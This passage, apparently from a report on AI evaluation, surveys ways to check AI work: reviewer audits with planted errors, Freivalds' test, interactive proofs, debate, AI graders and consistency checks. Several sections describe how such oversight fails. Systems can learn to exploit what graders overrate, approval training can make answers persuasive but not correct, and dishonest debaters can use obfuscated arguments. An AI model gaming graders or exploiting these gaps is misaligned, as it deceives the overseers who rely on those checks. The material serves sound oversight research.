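Approvals may also affect the next model. Earlier experiments found that training on human approval can make a model's answers more persuasive without making them more correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop with agents. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success in training, and the next model produces more confident summaries that are easy to approve.

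The evidence for this argument is strongest on skills, where some of it is experimental. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library, and using AI impaired their understanding of it and their ability to read and debug code. Those developers were learners, though, and experienced reviewers may lose their skills more slowly. Much of the evidence on fatigue with agents comes from users' own reports. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure it. The results from the company that He and colleagues studied do not clearly show tired reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved twice as many others without comment.

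People may also misjudge how well they are checking. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), 23 people on a university campus were asked to solve problems with AI. On one problem, the share who believed the AI's answer was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by 80.8 percentage points. The sample was small and the researchers ran no statistical tests, so the size of the gap means little, but the result is a reason not to measure an agent's success by asking its users whether it succeeded.

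### Planting errors to test reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who misses too many could take a break, move to another task or get more training.

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in an agent's code, and its reviewers find 12 of them (60 per cent) along with nine real faults. If the real faults are equally hard to find, the nine are 60 per cent of about 15, so about six are still in the code. With only 20 planted faults the estimate is rough, and the true number of real faults could plausibly be from 11 to 24.

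A company can plant errors in agents' code to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. The method's weak point is its assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. A person who plants an error has to understand the code well enough to break it, and will probably choose the sort of mistake that people make. If agents make subtler mistakes, reviewers will catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones, and the company will overestimate how clean its code is.

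An evaluator can estimate b in the marking formula, the rate at which reviewers pass bad work, by planting errors in the work they review. To estimate a, the evaluator can give reviewers work already known to be good, as METR did when it gave maintainers 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged. With both estimates, the evaluator can correct the score for the reviewers' mistakes.

### How reviewers can adapt

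People learned to use search engines without trusting every result, and they may learn to supervise agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are asked to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. This is a good objection to relying on people to adapt by themselves, but organisations can also change what they ask people to check.

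A company can check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. If it examines 200 random changes each month, it can estimate the share of good ones to within about 7 percentage points, whether its agents produce 5,000 changes or 500,000. Sampling therefore makes it affordable to measure an agent's success rate, but it is much worse at finding rare, serious faults. If one change in 1,000 has a serious hidden fault, a sample of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of the faulty changes.

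Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding as well. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must understand the design and the code's behavior deeply, but need not explain why a trained model acts as it does, since often nobody in the industry can. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. This would stop a team from approving work that none of its members understands. The audit is so far only a proposal, and it would not catch an error in a design that the team understands but wrongly believes is sound.

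Organisations can also insist on work that is easier to check. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish one logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. These rules make reviewers' judgements more reliable but limit what people learn about capability, because a company whose agents stop after ten steps has no record of what they could do in 100.

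People can sometimes test the results of an agent's work instead of reading it. A bank can count how many known frauds a new fraud detector catches without understanding the detector line by line. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. Tests also help little with a strategy or a legal argument whose result may not be known for years.

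### What a score means when checking is weak

Suppose that reviewers pass 70 per cent of an agent's work. The agent's true success rate depends on how often they pass good and bad work:

| Reviewers | Pass good work | Pass bad work | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Tired | 98% | 60% | 26% |
| Suspicious of unfamiliar methods | 72% | 10% | 97% |

The same score can therefore come from an agent that usually fails or from one that almost always succeeds. If the agent in the first row stays the same while its careful reviewers become tired, its score rises from 70 to 85 per cent, and a company could easily mistake this for progress. An agent's score could also fall as it becomes more capable, if it does so by using methods its reviewers don't recognise.

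Evaluators can estimate how often reviewers pass faulty code and how often they pass good code by giving them code with planted faults and code that is known to be good. They can do much less for research proposals, because nobody can plant a bad proposal among good ones, or correct a score for the reviewers' mistakes, until experts agree on which proposals are bad.

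## Checking answers that people cannot judge unaided

People who can't judge a piece of work directly can sometimes check it with arithmetic, a computer program or another AI system. The simplest cases are problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factorising. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

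### Freivalds' test

Other calculations seem to take as much work to check as to do. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns by the standard method takes a trillion multiplications, and so does repeating the calculation to check it. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. If a system claims that A × B = C, the checker does the following:

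1. Choose a list r of random 0s and 1s, with one number for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 300 million multiplications.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the system's answer C has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), then A × (B × r) is (41, 93) and C × r is (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. If r is (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0, so both lists are (19, 43).

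A wrong product passes a round at most half of the time. If an entry in C is wrong, then whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one of the two choices for the number that multiplies this entry can make the lists agree in its row. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error with a probability of at most (1/2)^20, less than one in a million, and take less than 1 per cent of the work of repeating the multiplication. The checker must choose r after the system has given its answer, because a system that had r in advance could arrange its errors to cancel out.

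### Open problems with automatic checkers

Programs can also check answers to questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a checking program. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and Epoch AI accepted only those that had resisted serious attempts. The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. It has no reference answers that could leak.

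One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the table, but a computer can confirm a proposed answer by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

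The checking program certifies the matrix but does not show how much of the work the AI system did. Epoch AI first listed another problem, about a group called M23, as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September it added a "human + AI" label for such cases. The importance of a solution is also a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was a conjecture two mathematicians had been unable to settle since 2019, but Epoch AI later removed the problem because it judged it not notable enough.

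Checking programs can usually confirm that a proposed solution, such as a matrix, works, but not that no solution exists. Epoch AI therefore estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution that a program could accept. The programs also contain mistakes. In July Epoch AI dropped two problems because their checkers would have missed correct solutions.

Most open problems do not fit this format, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results of October 2026 (21 per cent). Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore used 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a proof or disproof in Lean. Five AI systems attempted every conjecture once, with no human help and a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra settled two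 conjectures (3 per cent), and the other four settled none.

These low scores are better evidence about capability than a much longer list of announced successes, because the problems, the budget and the failures are all public. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and claimed results on 372, according to Leech and colleagues, but its problems and budgets were different. The 3 per cent may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a system can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

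### Interactive proofs

Sometimes a checker can verify a claim by asking questions, even without being able to follow a complete argument for it. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims to see a difference. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not at random, and asks his friend whether he swapped them. A friend who was bluffing would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 such questions correctly. If his friend gets them all right, the man still can't see the difference, but he has good evidence that his friend can.

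In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. For example, let g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y, and suppose the prover claims that g sums to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover states the formula g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 + 9 = 10, and continues.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 7, for x. The formula gives 57, so the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 57.
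3. The prover states that g(7, y) = 15y + 21. The checker confirms that 21 + 36 = 57.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 4, for y. The formula gives 81, and the checker works out g(7, 4) itself, which is also 81.

If the original total were wrong, the prover would have to state a wrong formula in the first step to match it. The graphs of the right and wrong formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so the formulas almost certainly give different values at a number picked at random from a large range. The prover then has another false claim to defend, and at the end the checker tests the last claim by calculating a value of g itself. This saves little work with two variables, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 cases to add up, and the checker still calculates g only once.

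In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, which implies that a fast checker can verify any yes/no answer that a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long that took. The guarantee holds however intelligent or dishonest the prover is. The method requires questions that the prover can't predict and a prover powerful enough to answer them. It also requires an exact mathematical claim, and no one has put a claim such as "this is good legal advice" into that form.

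### PAC verification

In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to machine learning, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts. A checker wants to know whether a model h from an untrusted developer is close to the best model in some class H, for a task distribution that the checker can sample. The claim is

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any model in H) + ε

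In probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, the checker must almost always accept a good model from an honest developer and almost never accept a bad one.

Measuring the error of h is easy with enough marked examples, but finding out whether another model in H would do much better is harder. For example, a class of medical tests might diagnose an illness whenever a blood reading is above some cut-off. A developer offers a test with an error rate of 20 per cent and says that no cut-off does better. As evidence, the developer points out that 20 per cent of all patients are ill with a reading below 5, and another 20 per cent are healthy with a reading above 5. A cut-off of 5 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cut-off misdiagnoses everyone in the second. The checker only has to confirm the two percentages, without trying other cut-offs.

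For a single cut-off, finding the best model also takes few examples. For more complicated classes, such as tests with many cut-offs, checking can take far fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for one such class, but also proved that checking takes nearly as many examples as learning for another. Mutreja and Shafer later showed that the number of examples needed for checking must grow at least as fast as the square root of the class's complexity, whereas the number needed for learning grows in proportion to the complexity. If the complexity rises a millionfold, the minimum for checking rises a thousandfold.

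In PAC verification, the checker must have its own correctly labelled random sample from the distribution that the claim is about. The certificate would show that a model is nearly as good as its class allows, which may still be poor. An evaluator of general capability usually wants the success rate itself, which can be estimated directly from a random sample if somebody can mark the answers. Because PAC verification needs correct labels, it doesn't help with work that people can't judge.

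### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a debater could direct the judge to the weakest point in its opponent's case. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a million invoices. One splits the invoices into halves and gives a subtotal for each. The other picks a half whose subtotal it disputes, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters argue perfectly, a fast judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs cover.

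Debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the faulty part of its opponent's argument. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest system breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither system can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge an error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not need to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The method accepts only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. An argument that needs 1,000 independent steps to be right is not stable. Its conclusion has a probability of 90 per cent if each step is 99.99 per cent certain,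 but only 37 per cent if each is 99.9 per cent certain, and nobody can estimate the steps that precisely. The protocol rejects such arguments even if they are correct, which keeps it sound but makes it less complete.

Experiments give a more modest picture of what debate does for human judges:

| Study | Human judges' accuracy before | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
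| Unfamiliar science and technology (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same topics, with several judges and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of COVID-19 claims. The other two come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study of 507 people that used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Hearing only one side did not help. In Carro and colleagues' study, advice from a single system left accuracy about the same (51 per cent before and 49 after). In the COVID-19 study, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent when a lone adviser disagreed with the judge's initial view.

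Each question in Carro and colleagues' study had two possible answers, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is not far above guessing. The starting figure was so low partly because they arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. By the earlier formula for comparing two systems, a judge with 57.6 per cent accuracy needs about 43 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge, while a judge below 50 per cent would favour the wrong system. Debate therefore made the judges accurate enough to be useful in large numbers, but not to certify any single answer.

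Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a likely reason. They had a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking with a critic than without one.

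A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. That supports giving human reviewers one critique instead of a longer debate. Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to confirm a bug an AI system has pointed out than to find it in a large codebase. Critics can invent faults, so reviewers have to check each one. If no critic finds a fault, how much that tells the reviewer depends on the critic's skill.

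### AI graders

Many evaluators use an AI system instead of people to grade the work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such graders are wrong on 24 investment-banking tasks, which take a banker about five hours each. Every task had a *rubric*, a list of yes/no criteria such as whether a fee is correct. Two bankers separately judged 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1 per cent, and a senior reviewer then settled the verdicts. Four AI graders got 9 to 19 per cent of the criteria wrong by this standard, and Dücker and colleagues' own grader was the most accurate.

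With about 104 criteria in a typical rubric, even the best grader would make nine or ten mistakes per task. All four graders did badly at tracing a figure from one file to another, with error rates of 14 to 29 per cent. Newer models were not always better graders, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly below the older GPT-5.4. The agents in the study met about two thirds of the criteria, so the grades were still a usable measure of their performance. If an agent met 97 per cent, the graders would probably make more mistakes than the agent.

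In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four AI models mark 224 real exam answers in school mathematics. The models were off by two points or more on 26 to 49 per cent of them, while a second human grader made no errors of that size on a sample of 50. All four models did better on AI-written solutions, making errors that large on 13 to 43 per cent. Those solutions may be easier to mark, but the models may also be more familiar with that way of reasoning. If familiarity is the reason, they would misjudge a system that reasons in a new way.

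Combining several graders helps less than we might expect, because they make the same mistakes. In Grayzel's study of olympiad proofs, the three models passed about 10, 18 and 28 per cent of the bad proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would pass the same bad proof about 0.5 per cent of the time. They did so 6.8 per cent of the time, about 14 times as often. Some of those proofs were probably nearly right and therefore hard for any grader, and adding more models of the same kind would not remove such errors.

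The share of passed proofs that are bad also depends on how often the system being graded is right. About a third of the proofs in Grayzel's study were good, and one in seven of the proofs that all three graders passed was bad. If only 5 per cent of the proofs were good, as might happen with much harder problems, about 62 per cent of the proofs the same graders passed would be bad.

Written standards based on experts' reasoning can improve AI graders. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes interviewing experts, turning their reasoning into written standards and tuning AI graders to apply them to AI answers about the news. The graders scored between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, against the experts' consensus on the quality of sources, and beat models without the standards. The company that develops the method reported these results. Matching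 a panel of experts is also a sensible goal only where the experts' judgments are reliable, and researchers judging proposals quickly had agreed with each other barely more than chance.

Graders become less reliable when developers use them to choose or train systems. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a developer who uses a grader to pick the best of 4,096 answers. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and the developer got only half the improvement that a perfect grader would give. Training with a grader can give worse results than choosing with one, because the system may learn to produce whatever the grader overrates. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, the grader's scores kept rising after true quality had peaked and begun to fall.

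### Consistency checks

An evaluator can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a system gives a 40 per cent chance that a law will pass by June and a 30 per cent chance that it will pass by December, at least one forecast is wrong, because a law that passes by June has also passed by December. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this method to test AI systems in 2023. They found that a chess engine far stronger than any person gave opposite evaluations of some equivalent positions.

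Such contradictions put a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 yes/no questions in two forms that must have the same answer, and the system contradicts itself on 80. At least 80 of the 2,000 answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 4 per cent. The method gives no upper limit, because a system that always answers "yes" or has a consistent misconception never contradicts itself. Developers can also train systems to be consistent, which removes the contradictions but not necessarily the mistakes.

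### Real outcomes

People can sometimes judge a piece of work by its results even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. They can check whether a drug works, whether a bridge stands or whether a forecast comes true. If a system gives a probability of 80 per cent to each of 100 unrelated events, about 80 should happen, and if only 65 do, the system was almost certainly overconfident. Unlike benchmark answers, the answers to forecasting questions cannot leak into training, because they do not exist yet.

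Outcomes can take a long time to appear, and measuring them can be expensive. Suppose an AI system proposes a diet that cuts the risk of a heart attack over five years from 5 to 4 per cent. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement would need about 6,700 people in each of two groups. The developer would have replaced the system several times before the trial ended. Evaluators can ask for forecasts about next week instead, but success on those is weak evidence of good judgement over five years.

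Outcomes also depend on factors other than the AI system. The reported $100 billion profit test for AGI would have measured the effects of prices, competition and the work of thousands of employees along with AI capability. A controlled experiment can separate these causes by comparing teams that use the system with similar teams that do not, but this adds to the cost. Some work may never have a clear outcome. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* singles out conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it.

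### What each method certifies

| Method | Tasks it covers | What people must trust | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | Problems whose answer is an object with an exact test | The program and the statement of the problem | One answer |
| Freivalds' test | Matrix multiplication | The checker's arithmetic and random choices | One product, with a tiny known chance of error |
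| Interactive proof | Exact mathematical claims | The checker, and that its questions are unpredictable | One claim, with a tiny known chance of error |
| PAC verification | Learning from data, for some classes of model | A fresh random sample with correct labels | That a model is close to the best in its class |
| Debate | Disputes that narrow to a point the judge can check | The judge, and that the honest side can expose errors | Nothing for certain, but verdicts may be more accurate |
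| AI grader | Work with written criteria or a reference solution | That the grader's measured error rates still apply | An estimated score |
| Consistency checks | Tasks with logically related questions | The rule that connects the answers | That some answers are wrong |
| Real outcomes | Work with measurable effects | The measurement, and that nothing else caused the effect | That the work had the effect |

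The methods with the strongest guarantees cover the narrowest tasks. How much that matters depends on how many important tasks are easier to check than to do.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task is ideal for this training when everyone agrees on the answer and checking is quick, works on many answers at once, follows true quality closely, and can rank good answers as well as reject bad ones.

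The rapid saturation of benchmarks fits Wei's prediction, but it can't show how many tasks meet his conditions, because people who design benchmarks choose tasks that are easy to mark. Wei acknowledges that checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years. He also observes that people can make checking easier in advance, for example by writing tests for a program. This moves the work to whoever writes the tests.

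John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* makes a more basic objection, that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Computer scientists often think of checking as easier because they study problems such as factorising, which belong to a class defined by having easily checked answers.

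Paul Christiano replied that a customer does not need to judge every possible program, because they can send back one that is too hard to check and ask for something simpler. This is a good answer when simple solutions exist, and it easily avoids Wentworth's example. Wentworth's stronger point is that someone who checks software for security must rule out every possible attack, while an adversary needs only one place to hide a weakness. Christiano replied that AI systems can point out weaknesses, which are then usually easy to confirm.

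Both can be right, because showing that a program has a flaw takes only one example, while showing that it has no flaw means accounting for every input. A claim of general capability is more like the claim that a program has no flaw, because its supporters have to show that no important task is missing.

Experiments with language models suggest that how much checking helps depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models gained more from checking on Sudoku and logic puzzles than on tasks where checking takes much the same knowledge as solving. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that better solvers were also better checkers on problems of medium difficulty. A checker that is far weaker than the system it checks may therefore fail on the answers that people need help judging.

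*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Models judged the steps of difficult mathematical solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps themselves. But this is a low bar, because if 70 per cent of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves every step unread also scores 70 per cent. The useful figure is the share of wrong steps that a checker catches, which is one minus b in the marking formula.

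*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can satisfy everyone when people disagree about what a good answer is. If editors split 70 to 30 over how long a report should be, a checker that always gives the same verdict can agree with at most 70 per cent of them. A better checker would not raise that limit, but an employer could by specifying the length in advance.
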